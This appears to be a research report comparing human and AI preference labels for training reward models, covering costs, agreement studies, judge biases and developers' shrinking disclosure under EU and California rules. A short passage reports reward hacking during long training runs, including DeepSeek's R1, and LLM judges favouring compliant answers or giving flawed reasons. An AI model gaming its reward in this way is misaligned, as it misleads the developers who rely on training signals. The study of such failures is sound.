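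Skywork began with its own earlier collection of 80,000 pairs. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) lists 7,221 human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer2 in the first version, and *RM-R1* (2025) gives the same number for the version that Liu and colleagues used. Some of the HelpSteer2 judgements, which Nvidia bought for its Nemotron models, have therefore influenced an Amazon model through a reward model from Skywork, a Chinese company. Liu and colleagues also used other public datasets with human labels, but don't give a total.

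The human contribution to the remaining sources can't be counted. The language models that labelled pairs for Skywork include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the public SFT datasets contain responses from DeepSeek-R1 and several Qwen3 models. Human preferences probably influenced all of these models, directly or indirectly, but their developers have not published how much.

### What a human and an AI comparison cost

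Several published prices for human labels come from one price list. *Want To Reduce Labeling Cost?* (2021) priced human labeling at $0.11 per 50 tokens. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) applied Google Cloud's rate of $0.11 per 50 words to a 304-word comparison and calculated $0.67 per human label, compared with $0.06 for a label from GPT-4. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) reused the $0.67 figure. The three papers are therefore not independent evidence of what annotators cost, and none of these figures is an amount the researchers paid.

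*Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024) reports spending $720 on human feedback for 2,000 comparisons, through the crowd-work site Amazon Mechanical Turk, and $100 on about 50,000 comparisons by ChatGPT. *HRLAIF* (2024) gives prices of 6.3 yuan for three people to judge one pair and 0.32 yuan for GPT-3.5 to label nine responses to a prompt, which form 36 pairs. Its human figures are inconsistent, since 36 pairs at 6.3 yuan each would cost 227 yuan, but the paper puts the total at about 150 yuan.

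| Estimate | Human label | AI label | Human cost as a multiple of AI cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, 2023 | $0.67 | $0.06 | 11 |
| *HRLAIF*, March 2024 | ¥6.3 for three judgements | About ¥0.01 | About 700 |
| *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, April 2024 | $0.36 | $0.002 | 180 |
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | $0.10–$0.70 | Not stated as a measured cost | – |
| Lambert, 2026 | $1 to over $10 | Under $0.01 | Over 100 |
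| Banerjee and colleagues, November 2026 | $1.30 | $0.01–$0.02 | 67–127 |

The latest human figure is also indirect. Banerjee and colleagues took the cost of crowd workers in a 2022 red-teaming project, which was at least $60,000, and divided it by the number of samples. Those workers were trying to provoke harmful answers, which is a different task from comparing two ordinary ones. The AI figure includes the cost of writing the conversations as well as labelling them, though the 32 votes account for nearly all of it. A single vote on a helpfulness pair would have cost about $0.0003.

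Large projects may pay more per label. *Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024) repeats an estimate from the newsletter Interconnects that Meta spent about $8 million on Llama 2's preference data. That is about $5.64 for each of the 1,418,091 comparisons that Touvron and colleagues report.

### How cost changes the mix

If a developer spends a share α of its budget on human data and the rest on synthetic data, the ratio of human to synthetic samples is:

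human samples / synthetic samples = α/(1 − α) × (cost of a synthetic sample / cost of a human sample)

Banerjee and colleagues use a cost ratio of about 130 for helpfulness data, which gives these results:

| Share of the budget spent on human data | Synthetic samples per human sample | Human share of the samples |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 130 | 0.8% |
| 90% | 14.4 | 6.5% |
| 99% | 1.3 | 43% |

A developer that spent 90% of a $13,000 budget on human labels, for example, would get 9,000 human samples and 130,000 synthetic ones. So a developer may spend most of its labelling budget on people even if only a few per cent of its labels are human.

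Price also affects whether a developer buys human data at all. Banerjee and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on human and synthetic data of equal cost. For $1,000, they could get 769 human samples or up to 100,000 synthetic ones. At every budget up to $1,000, the synthetic data did at least as well as the human data on helpfulness. With $13,000 of human data from HelpSteer3, two of the three models beat their best results with synthetic data. On summarisation, human data did not match synthetic data at any budget tested.

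Splitting the money between human and synthetic data didn't help much. For Llama 3.1 8B on summarisation, mixed data gave win rates of 52–56%, compared with 59% for human data alone and 72% for the best synthetic set. An LLM judged the wins, and it agreed with two of the researchers on 66–78% of a sample. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because models wrote the synthetic prompts and responses as well as labelling them.

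Collecting human labels also involves costs beyond the price of each comparison. Lambert calls a contract of about $500,000 small, with data arriving in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks. He expects teams to discard more of the early batches than of later ones for poor quality. Many teams new to RLHF therefore skip human data and use AI feedback or an existing reward model. The Rufus-Air team made the same choice at one of the world's largest companies, though it cites reproducibility, not cost, as a reason.

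### Industry-wide claims without a published basis

Some general claims about human labels would need figures that no developer or researcher has published:

- That AI now makes most preference labels. This is true of Phi-4 and Tülu 3, but the companies behind the most widely used chatbots publish no counts.
- That 98% of alignment data is synthetic. This is Nvidia's figure for a single model, Nemotron-4 340B.
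- That the human share falls every year. Nobody in the first table has published a human share above zero for two successive models, so there is no series to measure.
- That leading developers have stopped using human labels. Google and Anthropic both still mentioned human preferences in their recent model documents, without saying how many.

Lambert writes that model-written responses have largely replaced human ones in SFT, but that the picture is more mixed for preference labels. The textbook gives no percentages for either claim.

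## Whether AI labels can replace human ones

Microsoft, DeepSeek and Ai2 all trained models on preference pairs that no person had compared. Whether a developer loses anything by doing this depends largely on the prompts. AI judges come closest to matching human judgments on questions with a checkable answer and do worse on matters of taste.

### How often AI judges agree with people

Liu and colleagues, who built the Skywork reward model used for Rufus-Air, tested several labelling methods against their own "gold" labels, which annotators made with help from AI tools.

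| Who labelled the pairs | Agreement on objective pairs | Agreement on subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar gold examples in the prompt | 93% | 84% |

People working without AI tools beat the unguided models by 6 points on objective pairs and by 13 on subjective ones. The models that read gold examples beat both the people and the unguided models, but they had an advantage because the examples and the correct answers came from the same annotators. Their 84% agreement on subjective pairs may mean that they learned this small group's tastes, which other people might not share.

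Developers can filter out some unreliable AI labels by keeping only those on which several LLM judges agree, but people still disagree with some of the labels that remain. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a study of grammar correction, four annotators checked 100 pairs that three LLM judges had labelled. When the annotators reached a consensus, the AI label matched it 77.4% of the time if the judges had been unanimous and 57.9% of the time if they had split two to one.

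### What people added to Skywork-Reward-V2

Liu and colleagues started with 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, many of which had unreliable labels. Their method for improving the labels had five steps:

1. Language models described each pair, including how objective the choice was and what a good answer should contain.
2. Annotators checked a small set of pairs to produce gold labels, and LLM judges labelled a larger "silver" set.
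3. The team trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones.
4. For each gold pair, the team looked for similar unlabelled pairs. It took eight if the reward model had chosen wrongly, and fewer if it had chosen correctly with confidence. A correct choice with a probability of 0.6 led to four new pairs, and one with a probability of 0.9 led to only one.
5. LLM judges labelled the new pairs after reading similar gold examples.

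The team ran eight rounds covering about 1 million pairs. It then used two reward models, the latest one and one trained only on gold labels, to decide automatically which of the remaining pairs to keep. When people checked a sample, they agreed with 86% of the labels the method kept and 92% of those it reversed.

To measure what human guidance contributed, the team repeated the eight rounds without it. Training on the same data without curation gave an average benchmark score of 72.2.

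| Curated data after eight rounds | With human guidance | Without human guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable pairs only | 79.0 | 74.2 |
| With reversed pairs added | 83.0 | 74.5 |

Curation with human guidance produced a gain of 10.8 points over uncurated data, compared with 2.3 points without guidance. The team did not repeat the later automatic stage without guidance, so the effect of human guidance on the finished reward models is unknown.

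In a smaller experiment on one round, the reward model's improvement depended heavily on the annotators' tools. Its score rose from 71.0 to 71.4 with labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses. It reached 72.1 when annotators also saw the AI-written descriptions, and 74.2 when they followed the full procedure with search engines and language models. In a separate test, curation by language models alone added only 0.1 points. These results support combining people and AI, but offer little support for returning to unaided annotators.

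The best reward model with 8 billion parameters averaged 88.6 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. A group vote by the team's LLM judges scored 86.0. The group vote did better than the reward model on two tests of correctness (89.6 to 87.2 and 87.8 to 83.4), but the reward model was better at predicting the choices of Arena's voters (79.8 to 75.7).

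The team could not afford to use the strongest reasoning models of 2025 for large-scale labelling. Newer judges may need less human guidance, especially on objective questions.

### Expert preferences between research reports

Long technical answers seem a good case for AI judges, because few annotators have the time or knowledge to check them. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied AI-written research reports of this kind in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*. They recruited 16 experts, each with at least a master's degree, to compare 5,651 pairs of reports. At least three experts judged each pair.

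The team used these choices to train a model that writes a rubric for each question. An LLM judge then scores both reports on every criterion and takes a weighted average. Suppose a rubric gives "covers the main evidence" a weight of 3 and "reads clearly" a weight of 1. A report that scores 0.8 and 0.4 on these criteria gets 0.70 overall, and one that scores 0.6 and 0.9 gets 0.675. The model that wrote the rubric receives a reward of +1 if the experts also preferred the first report, and −1 if they preferred the second.

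The team compared this preference reward with one from an LLM judge, which rated the rubric itself for coherence, coverage and relevance:

| Reward used to train the rubric writer | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge's rating of the rubric | 60.98% | 61.50% |
| Experts' preferences | 64.63% | 64.81% |
| Both | 65.16% | 65.68% |

The percentages measure how often the rubrics scored the experts' preferred report higher, on pairs held back from training. Guessing would give 50%. The test set was a tenth of the data, about 565 pairs, so each figure has a margin of error of about four percentage points. For the 14-billion-parameter model, using both rewards instead of preferences alone changed the result on about three pairs, which is too few to matter. Using the experts' preferences got about 21 more pairs right than using the LLM judge's ratings, and the gap was similar for the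 larger model.

The LLM judge in this experiment rated rubrics and never chose between reports, so the experiment does not directly compare human and AI preference labels. To do that, the team could have trained on a model's labels for the same pairs instead of the experts' choices. The nearest evidence is that GPT-5 agreed with the experts on 59.93% of the test pairs when asked to pick the better report, while any two experts agreed with each other 71.4% of the time. Lv and colleagues treat 71.4% as a practical ceiling, but they scored answers against the majority view of several experts, which may be easier to predict than one expert's choice.

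The rubrics also helped to train a research agent. The agent scored 49.3 on DeepResearch Bench when trained with rubrics learned from human preferences, and 43.4 with rubrics written by GPT-5. LLMs grade this benchmark, so human preferences improved the agent even when AI judged the results.

### Sending only some comparisons to people

A developer can also combine human and AI labels, saving human effort for the comparisons where it helps most. The survey *From Selection to Generation* (2025) describes one arrangement in which a language model labels everything, a second model checks the quality, and annotators redo the doubtful cases. Miranda and colleagues applied a similar idea to preference data in 2024, with people labelling selected pairs and a model labelling the rest.

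Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, build on that work with a formula for choosing the pairs. It begins by estimating how wrong an AI label is likely to be:

s = μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p²

Here p is the probability, according to the model doing the labelling, that a particular person prefers response A. The average estimate from three larger models is μ. If p is 0.9 and the larger models agree, s is only 0.09. If their average is 0.5, s rises to 0.41, and the pair becomes a better candidate for a human label. The method then sets a priority for each pair:

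priority = s × w × (U + 0.5)^(−6)

U measures how accurate the labels for that person already are, on a scale from 0 to 1. The weight w can be raised by the developer for a chosen group. With the other terms equal, a person with a U of 0.7 gets about 1.6 times the priority of someone with a U of 0.8.

With true labels for 20% of the comparisons, the method recovered 75–86% of the gap between training on AI labels alone and training on true labels alone. Choosing the 20% at random would have corrected only about a fifth of the wrong AI labels. However, this training experiment used written profiles with synthetic preferences instead of real people. Real annotators change their minds and make mistakes, so the gain from asking them could be smaller.

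Choosing which items to send to people is difficult because a model can be consistent and still be wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared a method based on the content of each question with one based on whether the model kept giving the same answer. Across eight datasets, with Anthropic's Sonnet as the AI, the content method found 191 useful human corrections that the consistency method missed, and missed 26 that the consistency method found. The extra corrections were mainly about cultural judgements and which reply people would prefer, where a model may repeat the same answer however often it is asked. The content method also replaced more correct AI answers with wrong human ones, so sending more items to people can introduce errors as well as cost more money.

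Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, keep both kinds of label but give each training example its own weight:

loss = w₁ × loss₁ + w₂ × loss₂ + …

Their method estimates how a small change in each weight would affect the reward model's results on a trusted set of comparisons, then adjusts the weights. They tested it on 155,577 comparisons by Arena users and on labels from Gemini 3 Flash for the same pairs. The weighted mixture of human and AI labels gave better results than either human labels alone or an equally weighted mixture.

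People still had a large influence on these results because they helped to define the trusted sets. One contained 3,000 selected Arena comparisons, and the other had 6,796 comparisons in science, maths and code, labelled by qualified annotators or automatic checks. Human labels also vary in usefulness, especially when anyone can vote. When all the training labels came from Arena's users, weighting reduced the error measure on the science, maths and code test by 15%.

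Developers can also reduce the number of labels they need. Melikidze and colleagues selected pairs that a reward model expected to differ clearly in quality. Chat models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs did better than models trained on 60,000 randomly chosen ones. At a dollar per label, that would cut the cost of human annotation from $60,000 to $10,000 or less. An LLM made all the labels in this study, so the saving is untested with human annotators.

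### Biases in AI judgements

LLM judges can favour a response because of its position in the prompt. Developers can limit this by randomising the order, as Liu and colleagues did, or by having the judge compare each pair in both orders.

AI judges also tend to favour long answers and heavy formatting, according to earlier research cited in *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Using human judges instead would not remove the preference for length, which also affected Zhipu's and Nvidia's human labels.

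A preference for AI-written text is harder to correct, because it can push a chat model further towards its existing style. *StoryAlign* (2026) tested reward models on pairs of stories. The reward models were much less accurate when a person had written the better story and a language model the worse one than when language models had written both. A reward model trained for the task did better on the mixed pairs, so developers can reduce this bias if they have suitable human writing.

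In the grammar study, human annotators chose a freer rewrite over a lighter correction 83.3% of the time, compared with 66.7% for the LLM judges. Judging from the percentages, there were probably only about a dozen such pairs, so the difference is weak evidence of a general pattern.

LLM judges can also be biased about how a model should behave. Zhang and colleagues found that when annotators disagreed about whether a model should comply with a request or refuse it, an LLM judge chose the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. In a separate test on unclear prompts, a judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to answers that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to answers that asked the user what they meant. Training on such judgements could produce a model that rarely asks for clarification, even though nobody decided that it should behave that way.

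A judge can also choose the right response for a bad reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' explanations with those that annotators wrote for HelpSteer3. The explanations were flawed for 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 33.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Some were factually wrong, and others focused on a trivial fault and missed the main one. These figures are approximate because the comparison relied on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

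The team then gave generative reward models an extra reward when they chose correctly and their main criticisms matched the annotator's. This made the models more accurate than rewarding only the correct choice. A written human explanation can therefore provide useful training information that a preference label lacks. Because such explanations are expensive, the team also trained a model to predict the extra reward for pairs without them, and reports results comparable to those with human explanations throughout.

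A chat model trained on AI labels can inherit any of these biases. Long training runs can also lead to reward hacking, as DeepSeek found with R1, though reward models built on human labels are vulnerable to reward hacking too.

### Disagreements about taste

The studies above mostly treat one response as the right choice. Zhang and colleagues studied cases where people disagree, using individual annotators' labels from two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four annotators. The version of Nvidia's HelpSteer2 they used has about 12,000 pairs, including some that Nvidia had removed because annotators disagreed.

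Annotators preferred different responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, excluding cases where everyone had only a slight preference or none. Researchers read samples of these disagreements and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per pair. Length was a factor in 38% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Unclear prompts contributed to 20% and 22%, and errors in the responses to 14% and 24%. Annotators can disagree about length without either being mistaken, as when one wants a 50-word answer about gold and silver necklaces and another wants 350 words.

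An LLM judge gives little sign of these differences. The researchers recorded how often one picked a winner instead of declaring a tie:

| Annotators' views | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on the better response | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly called it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Disagreed about the better response | 73.8% | 57.3% |

On MultiPref, the AI judge was as decisive when people disagreed as when they agreed. Asking it the same question again would measure its consistency rather than the range of opinions among users. A developer could ask a model to imitate different people, but Ding and colleagues point out that these imitations are more accurate for some people than others.

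Human labels lose the same information if the developer reduces them to a majority vote. A standard reward model trained on MultiPref's majority labels scored 0.458 at identifying seriously disputed pairs, where guessing gives 0.5. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on all the individual labels to predict both an average score and how much opinions would vary. It scored 0.615, with almost the same accuracy in predicting people's choices. A developer can train such a model later if it has kept several individual human labels per pair. Nvidia usually keeps only the three closest labels, which removes many of the disagreements the training would need.

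### Cost, speed and terms of use

AI labels are clearly cheaper than human ones. They are most useful for objective questions, where Liu and colleagues found language models more efficient and reliable than annotators without subject expertise. They are less useful for long reports, since GPT-5's labels often differed from the experts' choice.

Labeling speed matters most when the model producing the responses is still being trained. Liu and colleagues' annotators took ten seconds to five minutes per pair, and InternLM2's annotators could not keep up with training. An LLM judge can score new responses during the training run.

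A developer that switches to AI labels may replace the responses at the same time, as Ai2 did when it regenerated existing datasets for Tülu 3, so better results after the switch don't always come from the labels.

Some AI providers' terms of use bar customers from building competing models, which can prevent a developer from using those providers' models as judges even if their labels are good. This was one reason Nvidia paid human annotators. A developer may be able to avoid the restriction by running an open model whose licence permits using its labels for training.

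## Whether disclosure has shrunk, and what the law now requires

Outsiders can judge a developer's choice between human and AI labels only if the developer reports it, and most developers report less than they did a year or two ago. The size of the decline depends on which documents one compares. The European Union and California now require developers to publish summaries of their training data, but the summaries filed so far contain very little about preference labels.

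### Successive reports compared

The grid compares two accounts from each of 11 developers. It covers the items a full disclosure would include, such as the number of labels, the vendor, and the annotators' pay and guidelines.

| Developer | Accounts compared | Details dropped | Details added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ai2 | Tülu 3, 2024; Olmo 3, 2025 | None | None |
| Amazon | First Nova models, 2024; Nova 2, 2025 | Use of human preference data | None |
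| Anthropic | Claude 3, 2024; Claude Fable 5.1, 2026 | Split of annotators' work between research and training | None |
| Apple | 2024 and 2025 reports | None | Rate of disagreement |
| DeepSeek | R1, 2025; V4, 2026 | Number of labels | Some use of human annotations |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both 2025 | How people and critics judge responses | Longer list of data sources |
| Meta | Llama 3, 2024; Llama 4, 2025 | Annotation steps, grades and shares by subject | None |
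| Nvidia | HelpSteer3-Preference, 2025; Nemotron 3 Super, 2026 | Size, vendor and guidelines for the newest labels | None |
| OpenAI | GPT-5, 2025; GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Mention of human trainers | None |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | InternLM2, 2024; POLAR, 2025 | None | Count of human labels, annotators' employment |
| Zhipu | ChatGLM, 2024; GLM-5, 2026 | Count, criteria and filtering | None |

Eight of the 11 developers dropped details, although DeepSeek and Google also added some. Apple and Shanghai AI Laboratory only added details, and Ai2 released its preference data both times.

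Part of the decline comes from comparing different kinds of document. For Zhipu and Nvidia, for example, the earlier document is a specialised paper and the later one is a report on a whole model. The OpenAI and Anthropic rows compare documents of the same kind, and each company's disclosure shrank by only a sentence or so. Meta's drop is harder to excuse because, as Wan and colleagues note, the company published no technical report for Llama 4.

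The starting year also affects how much change the table shows. OpenAI's row shows a small change because the company made its largest cut in disclosure before 2024, after describing InstructGPT's annotators in detail.

### How the transparency index scores human data

For the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a broader test of disclosure, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. They asked 23 developers to report on their flagship models. Seven did, and the team compiled reports on six others from public information. Two researchers scored each indicator separately, agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could then correct or add to their answers, and scores rose by almost ten points on average.

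Twelve of the indicators concern how companies acquire data, and three of those bear directly on annotators:

- Sources of new human-generated data. The company names its five largest sources, such as a vendor or its own staff.
- Instructions. It describes what it told the people who produced the data.
- Labour practices. It gives their pay, their protections and any country where at least a quarter of them live. It also gets the point if it says that it does not know.

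These indicators cover all the data that people create for training, so a company could earn all three points by describing how people wrote SFT examples, without mentioning preference labels.

| Company | Sources | Instructions | Labour practices | Basis for the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 1 | 1 | 1 | Says it acquired no new human-generated data |
| AI21 Labs | 1 | 1 | 1 | Describes its own annotation team |
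| Writer | 0 | 1 | 1 | Describes a rubric, but does not know the workers' conditions |
| Amazon | 0 | 0 | 0 | Gives only broad uses of human data |
| Google | 0 | 0 | 0 | Gives security reasons and general principles |

IBM scored 100% on data acquisition and 95 out of 100 overall, the highest score in the index's history, without disclosing anything about annotators. It received all three points for stating in Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* that it "did not acquire net new human-generated data" for its Granite 3.3 model.

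The statement rules out newly commissioned comparisons but not all use of human preferences, since the index counts existing preference datasets as a different kind of source. IBM also licenses data from Scale, presumably the annotation company Scale AI. It generated synthetic data for SFT and reinforcement learning with models that include Microsoft's Phi-3.5, and preferences from those models' own training could carry over into the data.

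AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, earned the same three points by describing actual people. According to Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report*, the company's annotators are employees in Israel who earn between $60,000 and $150,000. They rate responses for bias, toxicity, misinformation, consistency and accuracy, and rewrite the poor ones. AI21 also says that people choose between candidate responses from an early version of the model, but this statement repeats the index team's sample answer almost word for word, so it is weaker evidence than the pay figures.

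Writer, which sells AI to businesses, had annotators rank responses for DPO by helpfulness, factual accuracy and fit with the user's intent. In Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report*, the company reports 20 million preference pairs in total, far more than Meta reported for Llama 2. People probably did not compare most of these pairs for this model. Writer puts the model's total cost at $7 million to $8 million, including about $1.5 million for research and development. Even if all $1.5 million had gone to labels, Writer would have paid 7.5 cents per pair, far below Lambert's estimate for a human label.

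The average score for data acquisition was 31%. Google and Meta scored 33%, and Anthropic scored 25%. OpenAI scored 8%, or one point out of 12, so it missed at least two of the three points for human data. Midjourney, Mistral and xAI scored zero on all 12 indicators.

### Why the average rose and fell

The average score across all 100 indicators was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. Companies' behaviour changed less than these scores suggest, because only nine indicators stayed the same in 2025. The team wrote 55 new ones and modified, split or merged old ones to produce the other 36. It also made some indicators stricter, so a company could publish the same information as before and lose points.

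The rise in 2024 had a similar cause. That year the team began asking companies for reports instead of relying on what was already public, and the companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. As part of this, several companies said they used no human labour to create training data, and IBM later said the same.

Fourteen companies filed reports in 2024 and seven in 2025. The seven averaged 54 points, compared with 25 for the six companies whose reports the team compiled. Part of the gap may be because companies that agree to file are already more open.

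The group of companies also changed. Nine companies have scores for both years in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Their scores fell by five or six points on average, about a third of the headline drop. Mistral lost 37 points and Meta lost 29, while IBM gained 31.

The index also leaves out several developers that have published a lot about their labels. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia declined to take part in 2025, and Zhipu did not reply.

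The index's best evidence that reporting on annotators has declined is therefore a single point. Meta used to earn it for disclosing the instructions it gave to people creating data, but lost it with Llama 4. The grid shows the same change. As of July 2026, the December 2025 edition was still the latest on the index's website, so there were no newer scores to show whether the decline had continued.

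### Reasons for secrecy

Competition is the most common reason for withholding information. Anthropic's entry cites the need to protect "competitive advantages and intellectual property" for not disclosing information on 27 of the 100 indicators. Google argues that rivals could combine separate facts about its computing power and model design to work out its methods. Rivals could similarly combine the number of labels with the price per label to estimate what a developer spends on them. But they would learn little from knowing which countries annotators live in or how often annotators agree with each other.

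Google also cites security, telling the index team that details of its training data would give attackers "a roadmap" for reconstructing or manipulating the data. This concern is reasonable for web pages that anyone can edit. It could also apply to vendors, because an attacker who knew which company supplied the labels might try to get hired there. But figures for pay or inter-annotator agreement seem unlikely to help an attacker.

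Copyright lawsuits also discourage openness about training data, according to Wan and colleagues. Anthropic settled one such lawsuit for $1.5 billion. In December 2025, an OpenAI representative urged California lawmakers not to make developers tell copyright holders whether they had used their work to train a model, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025). Labels that a developer commissions should carry less copyright risk than books or news articles, but the prompts and responses in a preference dataset can come from other people.

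Contracts can also prevent disclosure. AI21 says its agreements bar it from naming its data suppliers, and IBM says a contract bars it from disclosing what it pays one of its suppliers. Not all contracts have such terms, since Nvidia named both of its vendors for HelpSteer3.

A developer might also worry that people would exploit published annotation guidelines. An annotator could paste them into a chatbot and submit its choices, or a rival could train a model to satisfy the guidelines without being more helpful. Keeping them secret offers limited protection, because annotators have to read them to do their work, and some vendors' documents have leaked.

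The three companies with the highest scores in the index, IBM, Writer and AI21, all sell mainly to businesses, although one company that declined to take part told the team that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies with business customers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers have more reason to ask for such details.

### Reasons for openness

Other researchers can check a method only if they have the data, as Curci and colleagues did for Delta Learning. Knowing only the number of labels would not have been enough. This argument is therefore the most demanding for developers, and it conflicts most directly with their wish to protect the labels they paid for.

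Reporting on pay and working conditions would let outsiders check promises such as Anthropic's "fair and ethical compensation". In Stanford CRFM's report on Google, the company points to guidelines under which all workers should earn more than the local living wage, but it gives no pay or locations for the people who worked on Gemini 2.5, so readers cannot tell whether they earned that much. A company may also not know how its suppliers treat their workers, as Writer's answer shows. A developer could solve this by requiring vendors to report pay, though publishing a low wage would not by itself raise it.

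Labels also reflect annotators' views. If most annotators live in one country, the model may learn local assumptions about politeness, politics or where to seek help. Publishing annotators' locations would alert users to this risk but wouldn't show how strongly those assumptions had affected the model, since two people from the same city can disagree and the guidelines may override their preferences. To measure the effect, outsiders would need individual labels or new comparisons by people from other places.

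The arguments for secrecy are strongest for labels and detailed guidelines, because these cost money to produce and competitors could use them directly. The arguments are much weaker for summary figures, since a developer could publish its number of annotators, their countries, a pay range and a rate of agreement without revealing any individual comparisons.

### The EU's summary of training content

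The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The AI Office (2025), the EU body responsible for the summary form, said in a presentation on the planned form that the summary should be broad in scope rather than technically detailed, and should take account of trade secrets. The European Commission published the final form, *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), on 24 July 2025 as a "common minimal baseline". The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and penalties became possible a year later.

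The form mainly serves copyright holders. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the form will help them judge what content a developer used and whether the developer followed the rules on text and data mining. This helps explain why the form has detailed sections on crawlers and public datasets but none on annotators.

In the section on synthetic data, developers must say whether they used any, in which media, and which models generated it. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, along with unnamed internal and third-party models. It says some of these models may generate examples for purposes such as instruction following, reasoning and safety. OpenAI does not separate model-written responses from model-made labels in this section, so readers can't tell whether any of these models acted as an LLM judge.

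Any detail about human-made data is optional, and the form's bands for the amount of data are too wide to show how much preference data a developer used. OpenAI ticked "more than 10 trillion tokens" for text. A million comparisons of 1,000 tokens each would total a billion tokens, or 0.01% of 10 trillion, so a developer could multiply its preference data by ten without changing its answer.

The prospect of penalties may have encouraged companies to file. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July 2026 and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, less than a week before penalties became possible. Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and xAI have also published summaries for some of their models.

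Wan and colleagues designed the index's data indicators to match the form, and they expect the EU's rules to raise scores in future editions. Higher scores seem likely for crawling and synthetic data, but less likely for instructions and labour practices, which a developer can leave out of the form.

### California's AB 2013

California's Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI for public use in the state to post information about their training data on their websites. Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025) describes the law's goal as helping consumers compare competing systems. The law firm Goodwin (2026) reads the law as covering companies that substantially modify someone else's model as well as those that build their own.

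| Item | EU form | California's law |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 2 August 2025, with penalties possible a year later | 1 January 2026, with no penalties specified |
| Labels | No separate question | Types of labels in the data |
| Human-made data | Optional detail under other sources | Part of the general description of sources |
| Synthetic data | Which models generated it | Whether the developer used it |
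| Annotators' pay and guidelines | No question | No question |

California's law comes closer to preference data because it covers labels. *AI Models and Training Data*, a disclosure by the writing-software company QuillBot, includes a question about types of data points, "such as labels or other characteristics". But a label can be anything from the name of an object in a photo to a choice between two answers. A developer could answer "preference rankings" without saying whether people or models made them.

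The required level of detail is also unclear. Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes that the law calls for "high-level" information without defining the term and has no provisions on trade secrets.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all published disclosures by 1 January, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert, while xAI sued California's attorney general to challenge the law. Inflection AI, a smaller developer, says in its *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) that its data includes datasets it commissioned and others made with "synthetic distilled data". The commissioned datasets could include human preference labels, but the description is too broad to establish whether they do.

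OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's public systems in fewer than 300 words. It repeats the GPT-5 card's wording about users, human trainers and researchers, and adds that OpenAI uses synthetic data. It does not describe any types of labels. Goodwin expects other companies to model their disclosures on the early ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, so disclosures this brief could become the norm. OpenAI refers readers to its system cards for more information, but the card for GPT-6 Astra no longer mentions human trainers.
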